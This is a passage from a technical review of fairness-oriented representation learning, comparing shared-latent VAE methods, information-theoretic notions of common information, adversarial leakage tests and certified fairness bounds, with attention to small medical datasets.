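The result therefore depends on how the researcher weights the two losses. On CelebA, Ma and colleagues got the best accuracy with a weight of 5 on the opponent loss and 60 on the relevance loss. Raising either weight above these values lowered accuracy but continued to shrink the equalized odds gap.

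### Comparison on smiling and gender

Both papers test their models on predicting whether people in CelebA photographs are smiling, with gender as the protected attribute, and tune every method for the smallest equalized odds gap. Ma and colleagues define this gap as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Park and colleagues used an average instead, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these. FairDisCo, one of the baselines below, is a plain removal method that penalizes distance covariance.

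| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE, 2025 preprint | 92.3% | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| CAD-VAE, 2026 conference paper | 93.9% | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| FADES | 91.8% | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Guided-VAE | 91.9% | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 7.4 | 5.1 |

The models with a shared latent have the smallest equalized odds gaps. The difference between CAD-VAE and FADES is modest, given that each gap has a sampling error of roughly half a point on a test set of this size. In the preprint, both models have larger parity gaps than FFVAE and FairDisCo.

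Guided-VAE, which has no shared latent, is about as accurate as either model. On UTKFace it reached 81.9%, compared with 81.2% for FADES and 81.7% for CAD-VAE in the preprint (82.8% in the conference paper). It was also slightly more accurate than CAD-VAE at predicting blond hair and attractiveness in CelebA. But its equalized odds gaps were much larger, at 20.4 points on UTKFace against 4.5 for CAD-VAE, and 56.4 points for attractiveness against 26.8. The case for the newer models is that they are fairer at similar accuracy, though CAD-VAE's 26.8-point gap is still large.

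Part of Guided-VAE's disadvantage may come from how it was tested. According to the preprint's appendix, the Guided-VAE classifier received the whole latent space, including the part reserved for gender. Jang and Wang describe giving the classifier only each disentanglement method's target-related features, but their results for Guided-VAE are almost identical to the preprint's, so it is unclear which latents the classifier used.

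Neither paper includes FD-VAE among its baselines, so their tables can't show whether setting the shared latent aside works better than cleaning and reusing it.

Ma and colleagues also ran a harder test on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in 95% of the training images. CAD-VAE identified 86.7% of the test digits, with an equalized odds gap of 14.1 points. FADES identified 78.2%, with a gap of 17.4 points. FairFactorVAE, a plain removal method, identified 80.7%, more than FADES, but had a larger gap of 19.5 points.

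### Why equalized odds improved more than parity

When error rates are the same for women and men, the formula given earlier implies a parity gap of Δ × (TPR − FPR), where Δ is the gap in base rates. Women smile more often than men in CelebA, and the figures in the table, apart from the 2026 CAD-VAE result, fit a base-rate gap of roughly 12 to 16 points. For a classifier as accurate as FADES, TPR − FPR is about 0.84, so equal error rates would produce a parity gap of 10 to 13 points. The parity gaps for FADES and the CAD-VAE preprint are close to this range. FFVAE has a smaller parity gap because its error rates differ more between women and men. For example, it may miss more smiling women or label more unsmiling men as smiling.

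The results also suggest that training didn't achieve its stated aim. If z_t were independent of z_p and z_m, and those two latents determined gender, z_t would contain no information about gender. That would guarantee demographic parity but worsen equalized odds. In the three-value split, z_t detects all 20 ill men but only 50 of the 80 ill women, so the true positive rates differ by 37.5 points even though there is no parity gap.

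The measured pattern is the reverse, as we would expect if z_t mostly encoded the target label itself. CAD-VAE's relevance loss and tuning for equalized odds both favour such an encoding.

The 2026 figures for CAD-VAE are harder to explain. Its accuracy is higher than in the preprint on all four datasets and its parity gap is smaller on three, but its equalized odds gaps and all the baseline results are unchanged to the third decimal place. The new parity gap on CelebA also doesn't fit the other results. Given a base-rate gap of at least 12 points, 93.9% accuracy and an equalized odds gap of 2.1 points, it should be at least about 8.5 points, assuming that about half the people are smiling and that every method used the same test images. The preprint's 11.2 points does fit, so it is the safer figure to use.

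### Counterfactual images with a shared latent

A model with a decoder can also generate counterfactual images, which show, for example, how a person's photograph might look if their gender were different. These images can be used to test whether a classifier is counterfactually fair, meaning that its prediction stays the same when the protected attribute and whatever depends on it are changed. The test is poor if the images are unrealistic.

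Jang and Wang replaced parts of one photograph's code with the corresponding parts of another's. Replacing only z_p changed the apparent gender. Replacing both z_p and z_m also added makeup when the new face was a woman's and a moustache when it was a man's. They then took a man with a moustache and gradually changed his protected latent to a woman's. FFVAE and FairDisCo produced a woman with a moustache, while Guided-VAE changed unrelated features such as the background or hairstyle. FADES produced a more natural face and kept the unrelated features the same.

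CAD-VAE gives similar results, and Ma and colleagues use z_m as a separate control to add makeup or a moustache step by step. These examples show that z_m contains features associated with gender. They are weaker evidence that those features also help predict smiling, which they must do to count as shared.

Both papers also measure image quality by shuffling some of the latents between photographs and comparing the resulting images with a reference set. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Ma and colleagues report distances of 1.07 for CAD-VAE and 1.17 for FADES, where lower is better. However, a model whose decoder did not use the shuffled latents would do very well, because the images would hardly change.

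The baseline scores also need checking, because the FADES supplement lists 3.71 for FFVAE and 1.41 for Guided-VAE, while the CAD-VAE paper lists them the other way round. One of the tables probably has its columns swapped.

### The CLIP test on FACET

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. Both teams trained their method on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, using FACET, a collection of about 32,000 images. Its labels include each person's occupation or activity and attributes such as perceived gender presentation and age group (*FACET*, 2023).

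The main result is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group that the model classifies least accurately. *SegDebias* (2025), which tests another method for making CLIP fairer, follows the usual convention of reporting this figure alongside average accuracy and the gap between the two.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 2.79% | 53.45% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 1.17% | 65.46% |
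| CAD-VAE on CLIP | 69.97% | 70.54% |
| FADES on CLIP | 69.83% | 69.22% |

Neither paper defines the groups. If each group combines an occupation with a gender, CAD-VAE would have to recognize every combination almost equally well. That would be surprising, because some occupations are much harder to recognize than others. *FACET* reports that the same version of CLIP recognized 18–31% of speakers, depending on their perceived age. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) found that a larger version labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 37.2% of male doctors, even though its overall accuracy was 64.3%.

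If the groups are just genders, a worst-group accuracy of 2.79% would mean CLIP misclassified almost everyone of one gender, which is just as hard to believe. The baselines and the new methods may have been scored on different groups, which would make the improvement from about 1% to 70% meaningless.

The FADES supplement also gives the worst group a better result than the average, which is impossible, so the two figures may be swapped. Both papers test a version trained only with the basic VAE objective. Its worst-group accuracy is 16.34% in both, but its average is 17.27% in one and 67.27% in the other.

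The FADES supplement also reports results with individual loss terms removed. Average accuracy fell to 34.15% without the entropy term, but was still 67.58% without the conditional mutual information term. This fits the argument that total correlation makes the conditional term partly redundant and that the entropy term prevents z_m from absorbing everything, but it is only weak support given the other problems with the table.

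### Causal graphs

Another way to handle related features is to specify in advance which ones depend on the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) introduces DCEVAE, which relies on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The user splits the features into those that the protected attribute influences, such as makeup and moustaches for gender, and those it does not, and the model encodes the two sets separately. To generate a counterfactual, the model changes the protected attribute and the features it influences but keeps the other features fixed.

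The latent for descendants includes features that depend on gender whether or not they help to predict the target, so it isn't quite a shared latent. Jang and Wang also point out that the two sets of features can be related. Age, for example, doesn't descend from gender but affects whether someone has a moustache. Making the two latents independent then conflicts with representing both sets accurately, much as in a two-part split.

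Drawing a causal graph requires expert knowledge. FADES and CAD-VAE avoid this by learning from the labels, so they can't distinguish a causal effect of gender from an accidental correlation in the training data. Both papers leave causal models out of their experiments because those models need extra annotation, so there is no direct comparison.

### Correlations hidden within a label

Even conditioning on a label can remove useful information if the label covers several things. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* gives the example of recognizing activities from movement data. "Walking" includes both strolling and brisk walking, and some people rarely walk briskly. If the activity code must be independent of the person's identity among all examples of walking, the encoder may lose the distinction between strolling and brisk walking, which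 matters because brisk walking is easy to confuse with running.

The paper's method, CoDID, groups the codes within each label into clusters and requires independence only within each cluster. A poor cluster can lead the encoder to discard useful information, which makes the next round of clustering harder. CoDID therefore learns weights that reduce the effect of mixed clusters and help split them.

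In one experiment, models learned to predict whether coloured digits were odd or even from training data in which individual digits correlated with colours. The test data reversed these correlations. An ordinary classifier achieved 79.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the method of Funke and colleagues, which conditions only on the known labels, and 85.2% for CoDID. Across seven datasets, CoDID's accuracy was on average 7.8 points higher than the best competing method's.

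CoDID has only two latents, and its experiments measure accuracy when correlations change, not fairness between groups. The same problem could affect fair models. If one form of a disease is more common in women, requiring z_t to be independent of sex among all ill patients could erase the difference between the forms from z_t. A shared latent could in principle record which form a patient has, but neither FADES nor CAD-VAE includes a loss that specifically encourages this.

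## Whether the shared information can be isolated

The usual motivation for a three-part split is a picture of two overlapping circles, one for information about the target and one for information about the protected attribute. The overlap goes into z_m. In the 80/20 clinic, each circle would hold 1 bit. The overlap would be the mutual information between disease and sex, 0.278 bits, leaving each attribute with 0.722 bits of its own. These amounts add up, but that doesn't guarantee that a variable containing only the overlap exists.

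Information theorists have proposed two definitions of what two variables have in common. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain both in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* and show when they agree with the picture of separate and shared parts.

### Two definitions of common information

Gács and Körner's definition, from 1973, covers only what someone could compute from either variable alone. It is the largest entropy of a variable W that is a function of each:

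$$K(Y;A) = \max_{W} H(W) \quad \text{such that} \quad W = f(Y) = g(A)$$

Suppose someone tosses three coins. One observer writes down the first and second results, and another writes down the first and third. Both records include the first result, so they have 1 bit in common, which equals their mutual information.

In the clinic, f assigns a value to "ill" and to "healthy", g assigns a value to "woman" and to "man", and the two must agree for every patient. Some women are ill and some are healthy, so f(ill) and f(healthy) both equal g(woman). Some men are ill, so g(man) equals f(ill). All four values are the same, so W is a constant and the common information is 0 bits. It would still be 0 if no man had the disease. It would reach 1 bit only if every patient of one sex were ill and every patient of the other were healthy.

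Wyner's definition, from 1975, is the least information that W must carry about the two variables to make them independent once W is known:

$$C(Y;A) = \min_{W:\,I(Y;A\mid W)=0} I(Y,A;W)$$

This is hard to calculate for most pairs of variables, as *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) points out, but Wyner found an exact formula for two balanced yes/no variables that differ with probability a:

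$$C = 1 + h(a) - 2h\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\sqrt{1-2a}\big)\Big)$$

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability p. In the clinic, the exceptions to the pattern are the ill men and healthy women, who make up 20% of patients, so a = 0.2. The probability inside the last term is then 0.113, and C = 1 + 0.722 − 2 × 0.508 = 0.706 bits. The W that achieves this minimum has two values:

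| | Ill women | Healthy women | Ill men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 78.7 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| W = 0 | 1.3 | 10 | 10 | 78.7 |

Among the patients with W = 1, 88.7% of the women and 88.7% of the men are ill, so sex no longer helps predict the disease.

The mutual information always lies between the two quantities. Karakasis and Saad explain that all three are equal only when each variable consists of a shared variable plus a private remainder, and the remainders are independent given the shared variable. The circles describe that case correctly. The coin records satisfy the condition, but the clinic's labels, with values of 0, 0.278 and 0.706 bits, do not.

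Wyner's quantity is also the least information that must be sent to two receivers in common if the total transmission is to be as short as possible. Suppose a hospital sends a long list of diagnoses to one office and the matching list of sexes to another, using one channel that both offices receive and a private channel to each. The most compact encoding needs 1.722 bits per patient in total. To reach that total, the hospital must put at least 0.706 bits per patient on the common channel, which leaves 0.508 for each private channel. If it put only the 0.278 bits of overlap on the common channel, the total would be larger.

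### Consequences for a shared latent

FADES and CAD-VAE are designed to make the two predictions independent given z_m. If they do and the predictions are accurate, z_m must carry at least 0.706 bits about the two labels, which is two and a half times the labels' mutual information. The three-value z_m described earlier carries 0.922 bits.

The FADES loss also has a term that rewards uncertainty about each label when only z_m is known. For any W that makes the labels independent,

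$$I(Y,A;W) = I(Y;W) + I(A;W) - I(Y;A)$$

The last term is fixed by the data, so minimizing the left-hand side is the same as maximizing H(Y|W) + H(A|W), the quantity FADES rewards. So when predictions are accurate, the two parts of the loss together favour Wyner's W as the shared latent.

Setting aside the shared latent that carries the least information about the labels is a poor choice if the downstream classifier receives only z_t. Among patients with W = 1, 88.7% are ill, compared with 11.3% of those with W = 0. If z_t is independent of z_m, the limit for demographic parity applies with W in place of sex, and the classifier can be right at most 61% of the time. With the three-value z_m, it can be right 70% of the time.

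Wyner's W also predicts disease and sex with 88.7% accuracy each, which is better than an independent z_t or z_p could. An ideal shared latent could therefore predict both attributes better than the latents dedicated to them, as z_m did in FD-VAE.

Zero common information between the labels doesn't rule out isolating a shared feature, because z_m contains features of an image rather than labels. Suppose we list every feature that helps to predict attractiveness and every feature that helps to predict sex, and lipstick colour is on both lists. We can read the lipstick colour from either list, so the lists have a common part in Gács and Körner's sense, even though the labels have none.

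Shared information is harder to isolate when two features are only correlated. For two Gaussian variables, the Gács–Körner common information is zero unless the correlation is perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, their mutual information is 0.21 bits, and the formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives a Wyner common information of 0.79 bits. Bone density and jaw shape, for example, might both differ between the sexes but have no shared component that could be computed exactly from either one alone.

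### An autoencoder for the common part

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, trained a model to extract a common part from pairs of images, which they call views. They relaxed the original definition, so that the two views no longer have to determine exactly the same value. They only have to produce the same probability distribution over the common latent. Training works as follows:

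1. An encoder maps each view to a distribution for the common latent and another for a private latent.
2. The program draws the common latent from one of the two encoders at random. The decoder rebuilds each view from this common latent and the view's own private latent.
3. The loss penalizes the KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions for the common latent, which pushes them to agree.
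4. The ordinary VAE penalty has a weight of 10 for the private latents and 0.1 for the common one, so it is cheaper to store information that both views contain in the common latent.

In one experiment, Kleinman and colleagues used pairs of computer-generated images of a coloured object in a room. Both images in a pair had the same object size, shape and viewing angle, while the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. They then estimated how many bits of information about each factor a classifier could recover from each latent.

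| | Each of the three colours | Size | Shape | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the data | 3.32 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| Recovered from the common latent | about 0 | 2.73 | 1.98 | 3.83 |
| Recovered from the private latent | 3.31 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The separation was very good, although the private latent still contained a little information about the shared factors. The model's other estimate of the common information, based on the VAE penalty, was much less accurate. It was 15.0 bits, but the shared factors contain about 8.9 bits.

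Kleinman and colleagues also proved that their method recovers the common part if the networks can represent any function. But the theorem requires a weight of 0 for the common latent and less than 1 for the private latents, so it doesn't cover the settings in the experiment. The data also suit the method because the private factors are independent by construction, which is the case where the picture of two circles is correct.

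A fair classifier starts from one image and two labels. Applying the method to the labels would find no shared information, because the argument that f and g must be constant also applies to probability distributions. Two X-rays of the same patient would not help either. They would share both the disease and the patient's sex, so both would go into the common latent. To isolate the overlap, researchers would need one view with only the evidence about disease and another with only the evidence about sex, and producing those views would already mean solving most of the problem.

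### What labels determine

Even if a suitable shared latent exists, training may not find it. A latent factor is identifiable if all models that perfectly fit the data recover the same factor, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling its values.

Without labels, the shared information generally cannot be isolated. Suppose an image depends on two independent standard Gaussian factors, u for bone texture and v for lighting. The combinations (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A model with these combinations as its latents can recover u and v from them and produce exactly the same images. It therefore fits the images as well as a model with latents u and v, but each of its latents mixes texture with lighting.

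Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any continuous prior with independent coordinates. Disentanglement could still work in practice if the network's design happens to favour the right solution. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

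They also found that stronger total correlation penalties made the coordinates of randomly sampled codes less dependent on each other, but generally made the coordinates of the encoder's means more dependent. Classifiers usually receive the means, so their inputs may have dependent coordinates even if total correlation was low during training. This is consistent with FFVAE's larger fairness gaps when its classifiers used means instead of samples.

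Labels for Y and A solve part of the problem. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A latent for sex is consistent if changing all the other latents never changes the sex of the person in the generated image. It is restrictive if changing that latent changes nothing except sex. The paper proves that labels for a factor guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness, provided that the image determines every factor and the model reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels.

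With labels for both disease and sex, changing z_p can't change the disease, and changing z_t can't change the patient's sex. Either change could still affect an unlabeled factor, such as bone density or lighting. Ruling this out requires labels for the remaining factors, or pairs of images known to share them. In a three-part model, the shared features are among the unlabeled factors, so this guarantee doesn't determine what goes into z_m.

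In the clinic, for example, z_m can be either the three-value latent or Wyner's W. Both fit a model with three independent latents and perfect predictions of both labels, but they have different contents and leave z_t with different amounts of information about the disease. Choosing between them requires a further preference, which could come from the loss, the size of the latents or the architecture.

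In practice, labels often produce better separation than the theory guarantees. Across 864 models, Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though each model was trained for only one of them. They attribute this to the models' built-in biases and think it causes confusion in the field, because researchers may credit the labels with a separation that the labels don't guarantee.

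### Correlated training data

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, found that correlated factors can make disentanglement even harder. A standard VAE assumes that its latents are independent. In the clinic example, if one latent recorded disease and another recorded sex, the model would generate ill men as often as ill women, although the data contain four times as many ill women. Träuble and colleagues proved, for continuous factors, that a model with independent latents can match correlated data perfectly only if its latents mix the factors. Training a model to fit the data well may therefore work against disentanglement.

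The independent three-part splits in the clinic get around this by mixing too, since they spread the diagnosis over z_t and z_m.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images in which they controlled the correlations. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at particular viewing angles. They scored how hard it was to separate these two factors in the code, with higher scores indicating more mixing.

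| Correlation between size and angle | Score for size and angle | Median score for uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was smaller on the other two types of image, where the scores were 0.17 and 0.20 with a strong correlation, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for uncorrelated pairs. Unfairness also increased with the correlation when one of the two factors was treated as protected.

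Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression to recover the factors from the two mixed coordinates of a trained model. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, where lower is better, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. This simple correction can fail when the mixture extends over more than two coordinates or when a factor has no natural order.

Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked even better and sometimes eliminated the measured unfairness. Such pairs are easy to generate for coloured shapes, but they can't be collected for X-rays when the factor is the patient's sex.

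### Leakage to stronger probes

For fairness, exactly what z_m contains matters less than whether sex can still be predicted from the code passed to the classifier. Most of the split models check this with an adversary during training, but another classifier might still predict sex even if the adversary can't.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound from earlier work that shows why. For any classifier that uses the code, the demographic parity gap is at most 2B − 1, where B is the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups. If a trained adversary reaches 55%, the best one reaches at least 55%, so some classifier has a gap of 10 points or more. The trained adversary's accuracy doesn't put an upper limit on the gap, because a better adversary might reach 90%.

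Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text encoders against an adversary until it did no better than chance at predicting the writers' demographic attributes on held-out data. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the finished codes, recovered those attributes with substantially higher accuracy. The result held across several tasks, attributes and datasets.

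In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of eight methods on six datasets. They trained each method at 11 settings, from no weight on fairness to no weight on predicting the target, and repeated this for 15 splits of the data. They then used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of model and their settings, to predict the protected attribute from each finished code. In all, they trained about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 automated searches.

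When the weight on fairness was high, the searches did little better than guessing at recovering the protected attribute from the codes of four methods. Three of these methods add randomness to the code, and the fourth rounds it to a few values. The other four methods produce deterministic codes without rounding, and the searches recovered the attribute from them well above chance at many or all settings. One of these, gradient reversal, made fair predictions on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, even though the attribute could still be recovered from its code.

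A correlation between the target and the protected attribute can't explain leakage at the final setting, where the loss ignores the target altogether.

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If every layer of a deterministic network gives different inputs different outputs, someone could in principle reconstruct the input from the code, so the network has removed no information about sex. They argue that common activation functions, such as the sigmoid, ensure that outputs stay distinct at infinite precision. But this also depends on the weights, since a layer that gives a feature zero weight removes it completely. The theorem therefore covers fewer networks than they suggest, and the experiments are the stronger evidence.

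The randomness in VAE-based split models should therefore help, but only if the classifier receives sampled codes instead of means.

### Certificates

A certificate replaces the trained adversary with a proven upper limit on the fairness gap of any classifier later trained on the representation. Jovanović and colleagues obtain one by restricting the encoder to a small number of codes. Their encoder is a decision tree, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same code.

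The best adversary is then easy to find, because it just guesses the more likely group in each leaf. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and every leaf is split 60 to 40 one way or the other. No adversary can be right more than 60% of the time, so no classifier can have a parity gap above 20 points. The program estimates the split in each leaf from held-out data and adds a margin for sampling error, so the limit holds with 95% confidence. The limit requires independent samples, but no assumptions about the data's distribution or the type of classifier.

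On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE code had 79.3% accuracy and a measured gap of 26.2 points, with a certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same code, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below the limit.

The restriction lowered the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 points. The certified limits can also be loose, especially with less data. On new prediction tasks that reused the codes, one classifier had a measured gap of at most 5 points but a certified limit of 57.

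*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the user choose a limit ε on the parity gap in advance. FRG is designed to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier trained on the learned representation exceeds this limit.

1. The program sets part of the training data aside, 10% in the experiments. It uses the rest to train an encoder that it expects to satisfy the limit.
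2. It trains a separate adversary to predict the protected attribute from the finished codes.
3. It runs the adversary on the reserved data and calculates a confidence interval for its parity gap. If the whole interval is within ε, the program returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The program doesn't try a second encoder after a failure, because repeated attempts would eventually produce one that passed by luck.

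The guarantee assumes that the data are independent samples from the population where the code will be used, and that the reserved sample is large enough for a t-test. It also assumes that the adversary in step 2 is the best possible one. In practice the adversary is another trained network, so a stronger classifier could exceed ε. Training it separately on finished codes and testing it on new data is still a much better check than monitoring an adversary during training. FARE avoids the need to assume the best possible adversary by limiting the number of codes.

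"No Solution Found" also counts as fair. With δ = 0.1, a method could satisfy the guarantee by returning an encoder in only one run out of ten, even if every encoder it returned was unfair. This wasn't a serious problem in the experiments, where FRG returned an encoder at least 90% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, with 20 randomly drawn training sets for each limit. On Adult, the limits ranged from 4 to 16 points. FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, while most of the six competing methods exceeded it more often on at least some tasks. FARE also stayed within the limits, but FRG tended to predict the target better, especially under strict limits. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, since a method with a true failure rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 20 runs.

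Neither paper certifies a model with a shared latent. FARE's calculation works for any encoder with a finite number of codes, so researchers could in principle round the output of a three-part model and certify the rounded output. They would have to certify the combined code that the classifier receives, not z_t and the cleaned z_m separately. The certificate would hold whether or not z_m contained only shared information. However, rounding each of 20 coordinates to two values still allows about a million codes, far more than the number of patients in most medical datasets. A useful certificate would need a much coarser code.

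## Small datasets and scarce labels

Medical datasets are often small, and many lack labels for attributes such as race. A split representation would be useful here if it let a model learn from fewer examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, suggest that disentanglement might improve accuracy in low-resource settings, though only to a limited extent. They also describe Park and colleagues' shared latent subspace as a way to lose less information.

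Their only source for the first point is *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, in which Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2020) separated an image's content, such as the shape and position of an organ, from its style, such as brightness. The experiment has no protected attribute and no fairness measure.

### Cardiac segmentation with few labels

The experiment used SDNet, a model that outlines parts of the heart in MRI scans. One encoder turns each scan into eight binary maps of the anatomy, and another summarizes its style in eight numbers. A decoder rebuilds the scan from both, and a segmentation network draws the outlines from the maps alone.

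Liu and colleagues relaxed SDNet's constraints one at a time and trained each version with 1.5% of the labels. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1. They measured the separation of content and style by the distance correlation between them, which is lower when the two are better separated.

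| Version of SDNet | Distance correlation (1.5% of labels) | Dice, 1.5% of labels | Dice, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| No Gaussian constraint on style | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Content not rounded to binary values | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Less restrictive decoder | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an intermediate degree of disentanglement works best when labels are scarce, but the evidence is weak. The first three versions cover a wide range of distance correlations but have almost the same Dice score. The fourth scores much better, but its correlation is only 0.03 higher than the original's, and its new decoder could have raised the score for other reasons. There was also little to separate, because the style code contained almost no usable information about the scan in any version.

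Neither the main experiment nor the appendix includes a model without disentanglement, so the study can't show whether disentanglement helps. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Cardiac Image Analysis* (Chartsias, Joyce and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this version of SDNet, compares it with two such models, a U-Net (a standard segmentation network) and a U-Net with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell experts' outlines from predicted ones, which lets the network learn from unlabelled scans too. SDNet and the U-Net with a discriminator both had 1,200 unlabelled images. The scores below are Dice coefficients as percentages.

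| Share of labels used | U-Net | U-Net with discriminator | SDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| 12.5% | 70 | 79 | 80 |
| 6% | 65 | 75 | 78 |
| 3% | 52 | 75 | 77 |
| 1.5% (one patient) | 21 | 67 | 73 |

With one labelled patient, the discriminator added 46 points to the U-Net's score of 21 without splitting the representation, and SDNet added another 6. The 21 may be too low, because the U-Net scored higher on each of the three parts of the heart (26, 33 and 35), but the discriminator clearly accounts for most of the gain. SDNet's advantage also looks smaller part by part. SDNet was 3 points better on the heart muscle and 1 point better on the right ventricle, but 1 point worse on the left. On a second dataset, which covered 26 healthy volunteers, Chartsias and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods with one labelled person.

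An earlier version of SDNet, from *Factorised spatial representation learning* (2018), had a much larger advantage. With 11 labelled images, it scored 0.415, compared with 0.080 for a U-Net with a discriminator and 0.026 for an ordinary U-Net. With 284 images, all three scored about the same. But the unsplit baseline in that paper seems to have been weak. When Chartsias and colleagues retrained their earlier model for the 2019 comparison, it scored 59 with one labelled patient, 8 points below the newer unsplit baseline.

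A comparison with only an ordinary U-Net can be misleading. *Temporal Consistency Objectives Regularize the Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that SDNet beat a U-Net by 12 points with 3% of the labels and by 5 points with all of them, but only SDNet could learn from the unlabelled scans. A hospital with few scans of any kind wouldn't benefit from this ability in the same way.

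### Whether disentangled codes need fewer examples

Evidence from simpler images is mixed. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) tested 360 disentanglement models on puzzles that require finding a pattern across several images. A second model generally learned the puzzles from fewer examples when it used more disentangled codes. For ordinary classification, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found no reliable link between disentanglement and sample efficiency, measured as accuracy with 100 labels divided by accuracy with 10,000.

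*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same ratio. On images of coloured shapes, its method kept 89.0% of its full accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 86.3% for the next method the paper names. All the methods in the comparison disentangle, so the result doesn't show an advantage over an unsplit code. The ratio can also be misleading, since a useless code that gives 50% accuracy with any number of labels would score 100%.

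None of these studies looked at fairness, where a three-part split has extra requirements that make small datasets harder to use.

### What a three-part split needs

Plain removal can work without target labels. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) points out that the encoder can learn from unlabelled images and labels for the protected attribute, and that researchers can add classifiers for different targets later. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays with the patient's sex recorded, but only 500 with a diagnosis. Plain removal can use all 10,000 to learn the code. In FD-VAE, the reconstruction and total correlation terms can also use all of them, but the disease classifier and adversary, which are the parts of the loss that distinguish shared information from information about sex alone, can learn from only 500.

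A three-part model also has more networks to train and more loss weights to tune. Plain removal needs one adversary and one loss weight, whereas FD-VAE has three adversaries, a discriminator and, in its first stage alone, three loss weights. Trying every combination of five values per weight takes 125 training runs instead of 5, and each run needs a reliable measurement of fairness.

Finally, the model needs enough examples of every combination of Y and A. If ill patients from the smaller group make up 2% of a dataset, a random batch of 64 contains 1.3 of them on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A loss that compares ill patients across groups, like FarconVAE's, has no such pairs to compare in those batches. The program can oversample the rare patients, but the encoder then trains on the same few people repeatedly and may memorize them.

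### How many patients a fairness measurement needs

Suppose a study has 1,000 patients, 20% of them in the smaller group, and 10% of each group are ill. The smaller group then has 200 patients, of whom only 20 are ill. If a classifier detects 16 of them, the true positive rate is 0.8, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

One more or one fewer detection would change the rate by 5 percentage points. The larger group has 80 ill patients, so the standard error for the same rate is about 0.045. The standard error of the gap between the groups is √(0.09² + 0.045²), or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 20 points either side of the measured gap. Even with a perfectly fair classifier, chance would produce an average gap of about 8 points.

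This assumes that all 1,000 patients are available for testing. If the researchers hold out 200 and train on the rest, the test set has about four ill patients from the smaller group, and the standard error of the true positive rate for that group rises to 0.20. Cross-validation can test every patient once, but each of its models still trains on very few of these cases.

Detecting small improvements requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the study would need roughly 31,000 patients with the same mix. Even FD-VAE's UTKFace test was too small to distinguish gaps of 2 or 3 points from zero.

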